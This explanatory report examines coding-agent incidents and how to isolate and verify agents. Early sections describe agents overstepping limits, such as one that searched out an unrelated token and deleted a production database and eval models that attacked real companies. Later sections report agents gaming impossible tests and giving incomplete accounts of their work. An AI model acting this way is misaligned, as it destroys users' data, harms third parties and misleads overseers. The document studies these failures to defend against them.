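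The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that a credential did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume (a unit of storage), though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It had no token for the deletion, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the file was on the user's machine.

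PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services, but the token gave access to everything in the Railway account, in every environment. The agent used it to send one request, which deleted the production database within nine seconds. Railway required no confirmation and handled the request as it would have handled one from a deployment script.

Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, because Railway stored them there. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

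When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. This explanation is poor evidence of what caused the command, because a language model writes it afterwards and can produce a plausible account whether or not it is true. Crane had in fact put explicit safety rules in the project's settings, and Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands. He concluded that the services an agent calls have to enforce the rules, since a model may not follow written instructions.

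Reports differ on how much data was recovered. Jacobs called the loss of three months' data permanent in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, and Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover it. Both accounts match Crane's first post, written about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible.

On Sunday, within a day of that post, Crane announced that the data was back. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, each say that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two men making contact. Abdelwahab likewise writes that the customer is "back up with all their data", and Tom's Hardware reported the recovery. Crane's agreement carries weight because he had been publicly furious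 with Railway a day earlier and had called in lawyers. But by the time the two men made contact, PocketOS's customers had already worked for more than a day with large gaps in their records.

Railway had backups that Crane could not see. It keeps separate disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer sets up backups. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard, which suggests that some of them may have survived. Neither he nor Cooper says which copy Railway used.

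Customers had little reason to expect this. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, limited to a workspace, a project, or one environment within a project, but concedes that the setup screen did not make the difference clear. Railway did offer a choice, and a token limited to staging would have prevented the loss. But these tokens only limit where an agent can act, not what it can do there. If the web addresses belonged to the live service, PocketOS would have needed a production token to manage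 them, and Railway describes nothing that would have stopped such a token from also deleting production storage. The option with finer permissions was for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

Railway made most of the repairs. All deletions through its API, and all deletions of backups, now wait 48 hours, and the company said it would review how it presents token permissions. A delay works better for a live database, whose loss somebody notices within minutes, than for data that nobody opens for a week. Railway also promoted a feature called Guardrails, which lets administrators disable certain actions for other users. At the time of Abdelwahab's post, Guardrails had two policies, both about exposing services to the public internet, so neither would have stopped this deletion.

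Crane told ABC News that he would keep using AI every day. He said the tools his company relied on all assumed "a human in the loop".

### A live database where a spare one belonged

Three months later, a developer reported on Reddit that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had destroyed a website's database. Antipov (2026) recounts the case in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), written for the Russian site SecurityLab. The developer was reworking the comparison pages of the website whose database was lost. He had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands and fix data problems by itself.

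The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. One Prisma command compares two versions of the structure using a "shadow" database, a spare that Prisma empties and rebuilds. The agent entered the live database's address as the address of the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database and rebuilt it from an outdated set of instructions.

All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two of the tables vanished because the old instructions did not mention them. The agent stopped, checked the damage and told the developer. He recovered part of the data from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild and refill the site. It was a personal project. Antipov reports no changes by the owner, only general advice to use separate test databases and read-only access.

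The only source for this story is one Reddit post. The mechanism is plausible because Prisma is designed to empty the shadow database. Asking the developer to approve the command might not have helped, because the command looks like a harmless comparison unless the reader checks which address follows which option. If the agent had been given only the address of a test database, the same mix-up would have wasted a few minutes.

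### A network that people believed was closed

On 30 July 2026, the same day as Antipov's article, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which disclosed three incidents from tests of its models' hacking skills. These incidents differ from the other cases because the agents had been assigned to attack, but any team running agents remotely could make the same mistake in setting up the environment.

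In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The tests ran in an environment from Irregular, Anthropic's outside partner. According to the prompt, everything was a simulation and Claude had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. When Claude found real systems, it mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

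The tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or its customers' data. That separation worked, but it protected only Anthropic. There was no egress control on traffic to the internet, and the only restriction was a sentence in the prompt.

In the most serious incident, four runs attacked the same company, took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. In another, the model published a harmful package that ran on 15 real systems, and the model also got into a security company's infrastructure. In the third, the model compromised another organisation's application.

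The earliest incident dates from April, and nobody noticed it for about three months. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and reached the company Hugging Face. That incident involved many agents at once and is covered later. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began, and notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to contact had not detected the intrusions.

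Anthropic plans to monitor test records continuously and check its suppliers more rigorously. It says validating every route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the fault. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-generated summary in its incident monitor, also reports a temporary halt in training and tighter security.

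Anthropic also suggests that a prompt that clearly stated which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the access. That may be right about these runs, but such a prompt would have left the connection open and relied on the model not to use it. The three models reacted differently to signs that a target was real. Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs. Mythos 5 suspected early on that the target was real, then reasoned its way to the opposite conclusion. An unreleased research model stopped, but only after it had compromised the application.

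### Files on one machine

The last case may not have involved a live service. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, published on 25 September 2026, reports a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The files were in a live project tree, the folder the developer was working in.

The source, a Reddit post, is no longer online, so the task, the command and any recovery are hard to establish. The exact figures come only from the developer, and TechRadar's headline includes the word "allegedly". If the figures are right, the agent removed about 470 files a second.

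Running the agent on a remote machine can limit the damage from this kind of accident. If the agent deletes its copy of the project, the developer makes a new one and loses only the work since the last save to the code host. But the remote machine doesn't reduce the damage if it holds the only copy, or if someone has connected the developer's real folder to it for convenience.

### Comparing the causes

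Most of these accounts come from people or companies with something to defend or explain. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a powerful token. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to defend it. Grigorev blamed himself, which makes his account easier to believe, but he reconstructed a late-night sequence of commands from memory and records.

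The public also hears mainly about the dramatic cases. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, while people rarely post about an agent that updated a website without trouble. Some damage goes unreported, and two of the organisations might never have learned of the intrusions without Anthropic's review. Only Anthropic gives a count of the runs it examined, and it found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This isn't a general accident rate, because the models were instructed to attack and ran without the usual safeguards, and the total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did.

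So we cannot tell from these reports how often agents damage live systems, whether newer models do it less, or whether people would have done it less often over the same amount of work. The reports are better evidence of what the agents' access allowed them to do. One deletion is enough to prove that a token for managing web addresses could also delete a database.

| Case | Would a remote machine alone have prevented it? | Which separation would have? |
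|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | No. The agent already ran on one | A development database for the agent, with at most read access to production |
| Kiro, December 2025 | No. The role's permissions apply from any machine | A role that cannot delete the production environment |
| Grigorev, February 2026 | No. The agent would still have needed the cloud credentials and the state file | A separate Terraform project and, more securely, a separate cloud account for the new site |
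| PocketOS, April 2026 | Only if the file with the token had stayed behind | A token limited to staging; backups beyond that token's reach would have limited the damage |
| Opus 5 database, July 2026 | No. The owner had connected the agent to the live database | A test database, with no live address or password in the agent's workspace |
| Anthropic's evaluations, disclosed July 2026 | No. The tests already ran on dedicated infrastructure | Egress control outside the agent, which someone tests before each series of runs |
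| 48,218 files, September 2026 | Probably, if the agent had worked on a copy | A disposable copy of the project, with the original elsewhere |

Crane's post does not specify where the file with the token was stored, so it is unclear whether running the agent on a remote machine would have protected PocketOS. If the file was part of the project's code, the remote machine would have received it with everything else. If it was elsewhere on the local computer, the agent would have found nothing to use and might have stopped at an error message.

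Grigorev's new laptop was part of the problem. It started empty, as a remote machine does, and without a state file Terraform behaves as if it has built nothing. This happens on every new machine unless the state file is kept in shared storage. However, any agent that can reach the shared file and has sufficiently broad credentials can destroy everything the file lists.

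## Moving verification where the agent cannot alter it, 2025 to 2026

The agents in the previous section damaged live systems directly, through credentials and connections. An agent with no access to production can still harm it if somebody accepts and releases bad code the agent wrote. Most teams accept code because it passes its tests. By default, the agent runs those tests in its own workspace, where it can change almost everything that determines the result.

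### What a passing test run depends on

Suppose the agent working on the shop's weekly sales report finishes with the message "all 48 tests pass". Apart from correct code, four things could explain that message:

- **Tests:** the agent may have edited or deleted one that failed.
- **Settings:** a configuration file decides which tests run and which failures count, and the agent can usually write to it.
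- **Installed packages:** the tests may pass only with the particular copy of a library that the agent installed or changed.
- **The report:** the agent writes the message itself, and may have run only some of the tests, or run them before its last edit.

Many of these changes have innocent causes. An agent switches off a slow test to save time and never switches it back on, or installs a missing package by hand without adding it to the project's list of requirements, so the code works only in this workspace. Sometimes it decides a failing test is out of date, and it may be right. In all these cases, the developer sees the same message as when an agent weakens a test to make it pass.

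Counts of test changes in real projects don't establish how often agents weaken tests. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) covers more than 1.2 million commits, or saved versions of code, from 2025. It found that agents were more likely than other contributors to modify tests and to add mocks, which replace a real component such as a payment service with canned answers. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of 9,704 pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before they join the main code. In that comparison, agents more often added tests, while people working alone more often modified and deleted them. The two studies may define a modified test differently. Changing a test is also often correct, and these counts don't separate changes that repair a test from changes that weaken it.

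### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Experiments can separate the two by making it impossible to pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took tasks from SWE-bench, which consists of real repairs to large software projects, and LiveCodeBench, which consists of self-contained programming puzzles. It changed the tests to contradict the task description. In one version of each task, a single test requires a wrong answer, such as 5 where the description implies 4. In the other version, the tests contradict each other.

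The researchers told the agents to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to modify the tests. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking these instructions, so nobody had to judge its intent. For the 349 SWE-bench tasks, the researchers also checked that the known correct repair failed the altered tests, and discarded any task where it passed.

Two later experiments applied the same idea to newer models. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the task's description. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, reused the LiveCodeBench puzzles.

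| Experiment | Model | Share of impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, repairs to large projects, one wrong test | GPT-5 | 76% |
| Zhong and colleagues, repairs to large projects, contradictory tests | GPT-5 | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues, puzzles, one wrong test | GPT-5 | 2.9% |
| Ozer and Nti, small tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% |
| Ozer and Nti, small tasks | Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% |
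| Ozer and Nti, small tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% |
| Ozer and Nti, small tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% |
| Ghosh, puzzles | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21.7% |
| Ghosh, puzzles | Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.8% |
| Ghosh, puzzles | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7% |

These rates apply when an agent has no honest way to pass, as happens when a test is wrong. They don't apply to ordinary work, where most tests agree with the description. The setup also matters greatly. Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 120 attempts at Ozer and Nti's tasks, yet passed 39 of Ghosh's 180 impossible puzzles. A clean record in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that an agent won't cheat in another project.

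In 16 of the 55 cheats Ghosh examined, the agent had fitted its code to the wrong test before running any tests, so cheating was not always a last resort.

The agents' own reports were unreliable evidence of what they had done. Ozer and Nti counted 264 cheating attempts across GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek, and only 72 of the reports clearly explained the conflict between test and description. Many of the others stated that all tests passed, which was true but omitted the conflict. In Ghosh's experiment, Sonnet and Opus did not mention the special treatment of the test in any of their 52 cheats until the harness prompted them for a final report, in which they disclosed every one. Requesting a report takes almost no effort, but the response is still the agent's own account.

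Clearer instructions help more. Ozer and Nti had told their agents to follow the description, but also that a task was accepted when all tests passed, so the instructions conflicted. They then added that the description takes priority and that agents may report a conflict. Seven models made 280 further attempts with no cheating. The effect was smaller on harder tasks. With stricter wording, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on contradictory puzzles, but only from 66% to 54% on repairs to large projects. Teams should give such instructions, but they can't rely on them when deciding whether to accept an agent's work.

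Cheating can also make it impossible to say how capable a model is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The estimated time horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures and over 270 hours if they count as successes. Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust.

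METR was looking for cheating. A team that only checks whether the tests passed would have counted every undetected cheat as finished work.

The type of cheating determines which protection works. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, the Claude models of 2025 cheated on contradictory repairs mainly by editing the tests, so locking the tests would have stopped most of it. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, the agents edited the test file in only 27 of the 264 cheats. In the rest, they left the tests unchanged and wrote code just to pass them, as did every cheating agent in Ghosh's experiment. Locking the tests does not prevent this, so a team also needs tests that the agent has not seen.

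### A verification run, step by step

A reliable check starts from the commit. Git, which most teams use to keep versions of their code, identifies each commit by a hash, a long number computed from the contents, so changing a single character produces a different hash.

1. The agent submits a commit. It hands over no installed packages, workspace settings or test report.
2. A new machine, created for this run, fetches exactly that commit by its hash. Fetching the latest version of the agent's branch is less safe, because the agent could add to the branch between the check and the release.
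3. The machine takes the tests, test settings and build rules from a protected source, such as the main branch or a separate repository, where the agent cannot write. These override any versions in the commit.
4. The machine builds the code and runs the tests without secrets. It has no production password or signing key, and little or no network access.
5. A separate job, which never runs the agent's code, records the result against the commit's hash. Only this job can mark a commit as verified.
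6. Any later edit creates a new commit with a new hash and no recorded result, so the check starts again.

Step 5 follows SLSA's rule on signing keys because if the test machine could mark commits as verified, the code under test could too.

The recording job still depends on the results the test machine sends. Tests often run in the same process as the code they check, so the code can interfere with the results before they leave the machine. A second machine can test a web service by sending the requests itself and comparing the responses with the expected ones. A code library is harder to test this way because it has to run inside the program that tests it.

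GitHub, which hosts code and runs automated builds through GitHub Actions, has applied part of step 3. According to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), when a workflow with elevated permissions runs on a proposed change, the service now evaluates the environment's protection rules against the repository's default branch, so that policy checks use a trusted version.

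Ghosh's experiment comes close to the full procedure. Each agent worked in a container with no network. After the container stopped, the host machine copied out the files and ran hidden tests on the copy in fresh containers. A program outside the sandbox signed a record of every tool call and every verdict. Ghosh later recomputed all 1,275 verdicts in the main study from the stored evidence and got the same results. The design still requires trust in the host, and Ghosh concedes that outsiders must take his word that the signing keys never left the host.

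### A weakened test in the online shop

One of the shop's tests checks that the sales report shows a $100 order with a $30 refund as $70. The developer asks the agent to make the report faster. The agent rewrites the database query and accidentally leaves out the refunds, so the report shows $100 and the test fails. The agent concludes that the report is supposed to show sales before refunds and changes the expected figure in the test to $100. All 48 tests then pass in the agent's workspace.

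The agent submits the commit, whose hash begins with 7c1e. The verification machine fetches it and replaces the agent's tests with the protected ones. The refund test fails because the result is $100 instead of the required $70, and the recording job marks 7c1e as failed. The agent receives the error message, restores the refunds and submits a second commit, 9b04, which passes. If the agent then tidies up a comment, the change creates a third commit, which the pass for 9b04 doesn't cover.

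The agent's edit to the test goes to a person as a separate proposal. The edit may be right, for example if the shop's owner decided last week to report sales before refunds. In that case, the verification environment rejects correct code until somebody updates the protected test. To keep such delays rare, the shop can run the agent's new tests alongside the protected ones and require approval only to change or remove an existing test.

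Agents also need a way to report a bad test. Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help when they found an error in the task. On contradictory repair tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

### Acceptance tests the agent never sees

The shop's agent could also have left the test alone and written code that gives the right answer only for that one order. That code would pass the protected test but fail a hidden test with a different order and refund.

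When Zhong and colleagues hid all the tests, the models passed almost none of the impossible tasks, but they also did worse on the original, solvable ones. Making the tests visible but read-only restored the scores on the original tasks but did not stop the models from writing code fitted to the tests. A team can get much of both benefits by giving the agent one set of tests to work with and keeping another hidden for acceptance.

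*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a second, hidden set of tests adds. Agents attempted 30 large tasks, ranging in size from a data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests covered each feature separately, and the hidden tests combined the same features as a user would, without adding requirements. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, while a hidden test might join them, group the rows and filter the groups in a single query.

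Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The gap tended to grow with program size. For each tenfold increase in code, the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent optimised for the score instead of the goal, but the term is too strong for some of the failures. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones doesn't by itself prove cheating. The agent may have failed to make the features work together. The distinction hardly matters when deciding whether to accept the code, because the program is wrong either way.

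StrongDM, which makes access-management software, has built its development process around hidden checks. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) describes how the company's agents took shortcuts that satisfied narrow tests. He notes that when a test is kept with the code, an agent can rewrite the test to match the code or write trivial code that passes the test. The team therefore wrote "scenarios", which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often stores them outside the codebase. A language model judges the results, and the team tracks the fraction of runs that would probably satisfy the user.

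StrongDM also forbids people to write or review the code. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thinks the most consequential question in software development may be how to prove that software works when agents write both the program and its tests. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* criticizes the approach, noting that a company building security software has come to treat human review as an obstacle. McCarthy explains the design but gives no failure rates, so his account does not show how well it works. Storing scenarios elsewhere protects them only if the agents' credentials cannot open that location.

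The evidence on language models as judges is mixed. Ghosh's judge caught all 55 cheats, which were plain ones on short puzzles, and wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. In Zhong and colleagues' work with 2025 models, the judges caught 86 to 89% of cheats on the puzzles but only 42 to 65% on repairs to large projects, and one accepted an agent's claim that its wrong code preserved compatibility with older versions. A judge can give reason to doubt a test result, but the test should decide wherever the requirement is precise enough to test.

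Hidden tests also become less effective if the agent can submit without limit and see the exact input behind every failure, because it gradually learns the tests. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average honest pass rate from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate from 33% to 38%. A team can slow this by telling the agent which requirement failed without revealing the test's values, and by replacing hidden tests from time to time.

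### Protecting the verification environment

The verification machine has to run the submitted code, which may contain anything the agent wrote or copied. The machine therefore needs its own sandbox, with egress control and no valuable credentials. It also must not share writable components with the experiments or the release process.

SLSA's rules against leftovers between builds and false cache entries apply here to the runner, the machine that runs automated jobs, and to the build cache, which stores downloaded packages and partly built files to save time. If the verification job can write to a cache that the release job later reads, submitted code can influence the release without passing any test.

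GitHub Actions had both a credential problem and a cache problem. One type of workflow starts automatically when somebody proposes a change, even from outside the project. It runs with the main project's privileges, which can include secrets and a token with write access (The Hacker News, 2026). These privileges are useful for tasks such as labelling proposals, but dangerous if the workflow also runs the proposed code.

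In June 2026, GitHub's standard tool for fetching code began blocking, by default, the most common unsafe ways of fetching outside code into these workflows. GitHub (2026) warns that a workflow can still fetch the code with other commands, and that the change doesn't cover other types of event. That month, GitHub also made the main branch's cache read-only for jobs that people without write access can start (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). Previously, people could use such jobs to plant cache entries that a trusted workflow would later load and run.

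*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) traces an unauthorised release of the coding agent Cline in February 2026 to an AI workflow that shared a cache with the release workflow. It reports that Cline's makers have removed caches from every workflow that handles publishing credentials.

GitHub's cache change is aimed at outsiders, but a company's own coding agent often has write access to the repository, so the team itself has to keep the agent's builds away from the release cache. The simplest way is to give the experimental, verification and release jobs separate caches and a new runner for each run. Builds are then slower because each environment has to download and build more. A shared cache that only trusted builds can write to recovers some of the lost time.

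### Realistic conditions and preview environments

Many developers object that isolation makes agents worse at their work. In *Verification*, Schultz wants to give agents a "lab" where they can build the program, run it and look at the result. If an agent only edits files, a person has to check whether the change works, which is impractical once tasks last for hours.

Philogene (2026), in *Coding Agents Write the Code. Who Verifies It Works?*, describes an agent that took ten minutes to add a filter to a web service, with its tests passing in the sandbox. Philogene then spent an hour deploying and checking the change, and found that the filter broke on empty lists. He writes that "security demands isolation, and verification demands access to real infrastructure." He runs Qovery, which sells such infrastructure, but the problem is real. Cernja (2026), in *Sandboxing an agent's code isn't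 the same as trusting it*, points to database queries that work on an empty table and fail on a full one, and to test databases that handle some commands differently from the real product.

However, the agent's own testing gives it feedback, which is better under realistic conditions, while the team uses independent testing to decide whether to accept the change. The agent's lab can therefore be as realistic as the team can make it, provided that it contains only copies of live systems and that the team doesn't treat its results as acceptance. Schultz also wants agents to search live error logs, and a read-only credential is enough for that.

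Preview environments can make both testing and review more realistic. A preview environment is a complete running copy of an application for one proposed change, with its own database and web address. Cernja's company, Encore, creates one when a developer or agent opens a pull request and deletes it when the pull request closes. Tests run there against a real database, and the reviewer can try out the change instead of only reading the code.

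In Qovery's product, the agent works inside the preview environment, where it deploys the application and runs the tests. The reviewer then gets a link to the same deployment. This is convenient, but the agent may have corrected a setting or a database row by hand, and that correction won't be in the commit. The reviewer would then be approving a deployment that doesn't match the code. For acceptance, the verification environment should build a second preview from the commit alone.

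Encore can fill a preview's database with a copy of the main one, which risks exposing customers' records to code that nobody has accepted yet. Cernja states that the previews are for code the team expects to work and that Encore is not a sandbox for untrusted code. To preview agents' changes, a team would need to add a sandbox and use invented or anonymised data.

A preview cannot contain a private copy of every outside service, so the shop can use its payment company's test mode instead. StrongDM built imitations of six services, including Slack and Google Drive, and McCarthy writes that the company can run thousands of scenarios an hour against them without hitting usage limits or risking damage to the live services. But an imitation can differ from the real service, so code that works with the imitation can still fail with the real one.

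### Wrong code that passes every test

Moving the tests out of the agent's workspace makes their results trustworthy, but the tests can still be incomplete. If the shop has no test for an order refunded in two parts, code that counts only the first refund will pass in both the agent's workspace and the verification environment.

Engineers at the monitoring company Datadog had an agent write a replacement for Redis, a widely used in-memory database. Within a few hours, the agent had a working server that passed its tests. Keles, Menon and colleagues report in *Closing the verification loop* that many details were subtly wrong, including error messages that looked reasonable but differed from those of Redis.

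The team added checks one layer at a time, each because something had got past the layer before:

1. A simple reference program ran alongside the server and compared the answers after every operation. It could not detect faults that depend on timing.
2. A simulation injected faults and replayed them exactly. It needed precise statements of what must always be true, so the team wrote formal specifications of the design.
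3. Redis's own test suite checked the commands that the new server supported.
4. A copy of real traffic went to the new server and to a normal Redis installation. The new server turned out to use eight times as much memory.

On a later project built the same way, stating the requirements precisely took two to three times the mental effort of writing the code. The engineers consider this worthwhile because they can also check every future change against those requirements. But they concede that an incomplete set of requirements can give "automated confidence in incorrect behavior", and they rely on monitoring the running system to find what the checks missed. Datadog sells monitoring, but the memory problem supports the case for it, since the earlier tests had not exposed that problem.

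*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 agent-written pull requests in Java and Python. Of those that changed code under test, 50.4% neither added nor modified a test. Existing tests may cover some of these changes, but others may pass verification only because no test checks the new behaviour.

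## Many agents at once on shared infrastructure, late 2025 to autumn 2026

During 2025, some developers began to run several coding agents at once, each on its own task. That October, Willison (2025) described in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle* how he started doing this too. He had been sceptical because he reviews what agents write and could barely keep up with one. He then found tasks that need little review, such as throwaway research code or small repairs like clearing a warning from the test suite. He gave each agent a fresh copy of the repository and often ran it without approval prompts, but said he ought to start using containers to limit the damage they could do.

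The number of agents running at once grew quickly. Photoroom was running ten to fifteen by April 2026, and AI companies run far more when they train and test models. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites a training platform at the Chinese company DeepSeek that hosts over 380,000 sandboxes at once.

### What separate copies of the code leave shared

Many tools for parallel agents rely on Git worktrees. A worktree is an extra working folder attached to the same repository, with its own branch. It stops agents from overwriting each other's files, but the agents still share almost everything else a running application needs.

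*Running parallel coding agents is an environment problem* describes two Claude Code sessions that interfered with each other even though they ran in separate folders. Both copies of the application tried to listen on port 8000 (a port is a numbered address on a machine that normally only one program can use at a time). They also shared a PostgreSQL database and a group of containers for background services. At one point an agent broke the other copy by running a migration, which changes a database's structure. *Scaling AI Agents with Aspire* (Dresher, 2026) reports the same port conflict with Aspire, a Microsoft tool that starts all the parts of an application together. The conflict prevented the second copy from starting.

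The port conflict is easier to diagnose, because the error message shows the cause. After the migration, the other agent may see only a failing test. It has no reason to suspect another agent's change, so it may try to fix code that was correct.

This is interference: one agent spoils another's result, though neither has done anything wrong by itself. Spread is a different problem, in which one failure damages many agents' work at once. Most shared components allow both, as the online shop would find if it ran many agents:

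| Shared component | Interference | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Ports | A second copy of the shop can't start, or its tests reach the first copy | One stuck program blocks the port for every later copy |
| Database | One agent's migration makes another's tests fail | One deletion removes every agent's test data |
| Container services | An agent restarts the email service while another is testing it | A stopped service halts all the agents |
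| Caches | Half-built files from one task end up in another | A bad entry gets into every later build |
| Tokens | The log can't show which agent acted | One leaked token exposes everything it covers, and cancelling it stops everyone |
| Quotas | One agent uses up the hour's allowance of calls | A loop spends the whole team's monthly budget |
| Job queues | An agent cancels a job with a similar name | A flood of small jobs delays all the others |
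| Storage | Two agents write to the same file | One deletion takes all the work, and at PocketOS it took the backups too |

Worktrees also share one repository, so an agent that changes a Git setting or deletes a branch in one worktree can affect all the others. Giving each agent its own full copy of the repository avoids this.

### Agents on university clusters

University clusters are a useful place to look for these problems because their users share machines with strangers. At CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, a common problem starts with the login. Researchers connect through a gateway and confirm the connection on a second device. An agent cannot complete the second step, and it tends to treat the failure as temporary and try again.

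MIT CSAIL's security software blocks a network address after repeated failed connection attempts. The first block lasts two minutes and the length doubles each time, so the tenth lasts about 17 hours. Everyone else at the same address, such as colleagues on a shared workstation, loses access too. CSAIL's *Agentic Coding Best Practices* tells agents to stop after a single failed connection and ask the user for help.

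The laboratory's remedy is for the researcher to log in by hand and let the agent reuse the open connection. This prevents the lockouts, but the agent can then connect to other CSAIL machines without another check on the second device.

MIT CSAIL also bars agents from the servers where people submit jobs, and a script kills any it finds there. The laboratory keeps agents off the public login servers because an agent that indexes a large file tree can make a server unresponsive for everybody. Agents also read and write many small files, which slows the shared storage. The laboratory therefore recommends running the agent on the researcher's own laptop in almost every case and sending only jobs that are ready to run to the cluster. If the work must run near the data, the researcher can use a workstation, a group's own server, or a machine reserved through the job queue.

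Photoroom moved its agents in the opposite direction, to protect what was on the laptop. CSAIL's policy protects machines that other people need.

Aalto University in Finland allows agents on its Triton cluster but gives coding tools a separate login server, so the main one should keep working if an agent brings theirs down. Aalto Scientific Computing's *AI Agents on HPC* lists three behaviors that are harmless on a laptop but disruptive on a cluster: checking the job queue constantly, submitting tens of thousands of small jobs, and reading or writing files too heavily. It provides rules for users to paste into an agent's instructions, which tell the agent to wait at least 15 seconds between queries, group small jobs together, and ask before it submits or cancels anything.

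A limit on each agent does not limit the total number of queries. Fifty agents that each wait 15 seconds between queries still send 200 a minute, which may be why Aalto Scientific Computing also asks users to run, ideally, only one agent. Most of these rules are only written instructions to the agent, and agents in earlier cases ignored such instructions. The enforceable ones are the address block, the separate server, and the administrators' right to kill agent processes without notice. Neither university reports how often agents have caused trouble.

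### Separating the agents, from cheap to expensive

A separate working copy uses a little disk space and stops agents from overwriting each other's files. The blogger with the two sessions preferred plain folder copies to worktrees, because an application usually needs settings files that are not in version control. But these files often hold passwords and the database address, so every copy may start with the same credentials and connect to the same data. The blogger wrote a script that assigns ports based on the folder's name (the folder `project-3` gets ports 8003 and 5176), gives each copy its own database, and rejects settings that belong to another copy.

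Giving each agent its own container or virtual machine solves the port problem more neatly. Each has its own network addresses, so fifty copies of the shop can all use port 8000. This also separates running programs, installed packages and temporary files, and lets the host cap each agent's memory. However, it uses more memory overall and takes longer to start. How well this isolates agents depends on the type of sandbox, and agents with the same token still share any outside database or cloud account the token gives access to.

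The database usually needs its own solution. A small database with invented customers takes seconds to create and is enough for many tasks. If an agent needs realistic data volumes, the team can give it a full copy, but fifty copies of a 200-gigabyte database take up 10 terabytes. Copy-on-write storage needs less space because it keeps one shared original and records only what each agent changes. In each case, an agent that runs a migration can break only its own database.

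The team can also divide the cloud into namespaces or accounts. A namespace is a named section of a cluster, with its own permissions and quotas, and is easy to create. All namespaces still depend on the same cluster, so a fault in the cluster's management software affects every agent. A separate cloud account has its own credentials, quotas and bill, and a token for one account normally gives no access to another. Accounts take work to set up and maintain, which is why Grigorev kept both his sites in one. A team with fifty agents might reasonably use a single account for all experiments, with a namespace for each agent, as long as production is in a different account.

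Limits on computing time, memory, number of jobs and spending are useful at every level. They stop an endless loop from using up what the other agents need, though they don't prevent a wrong deletion. A limit has to refuse further requests once it is reached, because an alert may arrive after the money is spent. It also has to apply to each agent separately. If fifty agents share one $2,000 budget, a single looping agent can use it all up and stop the other forty-nine.

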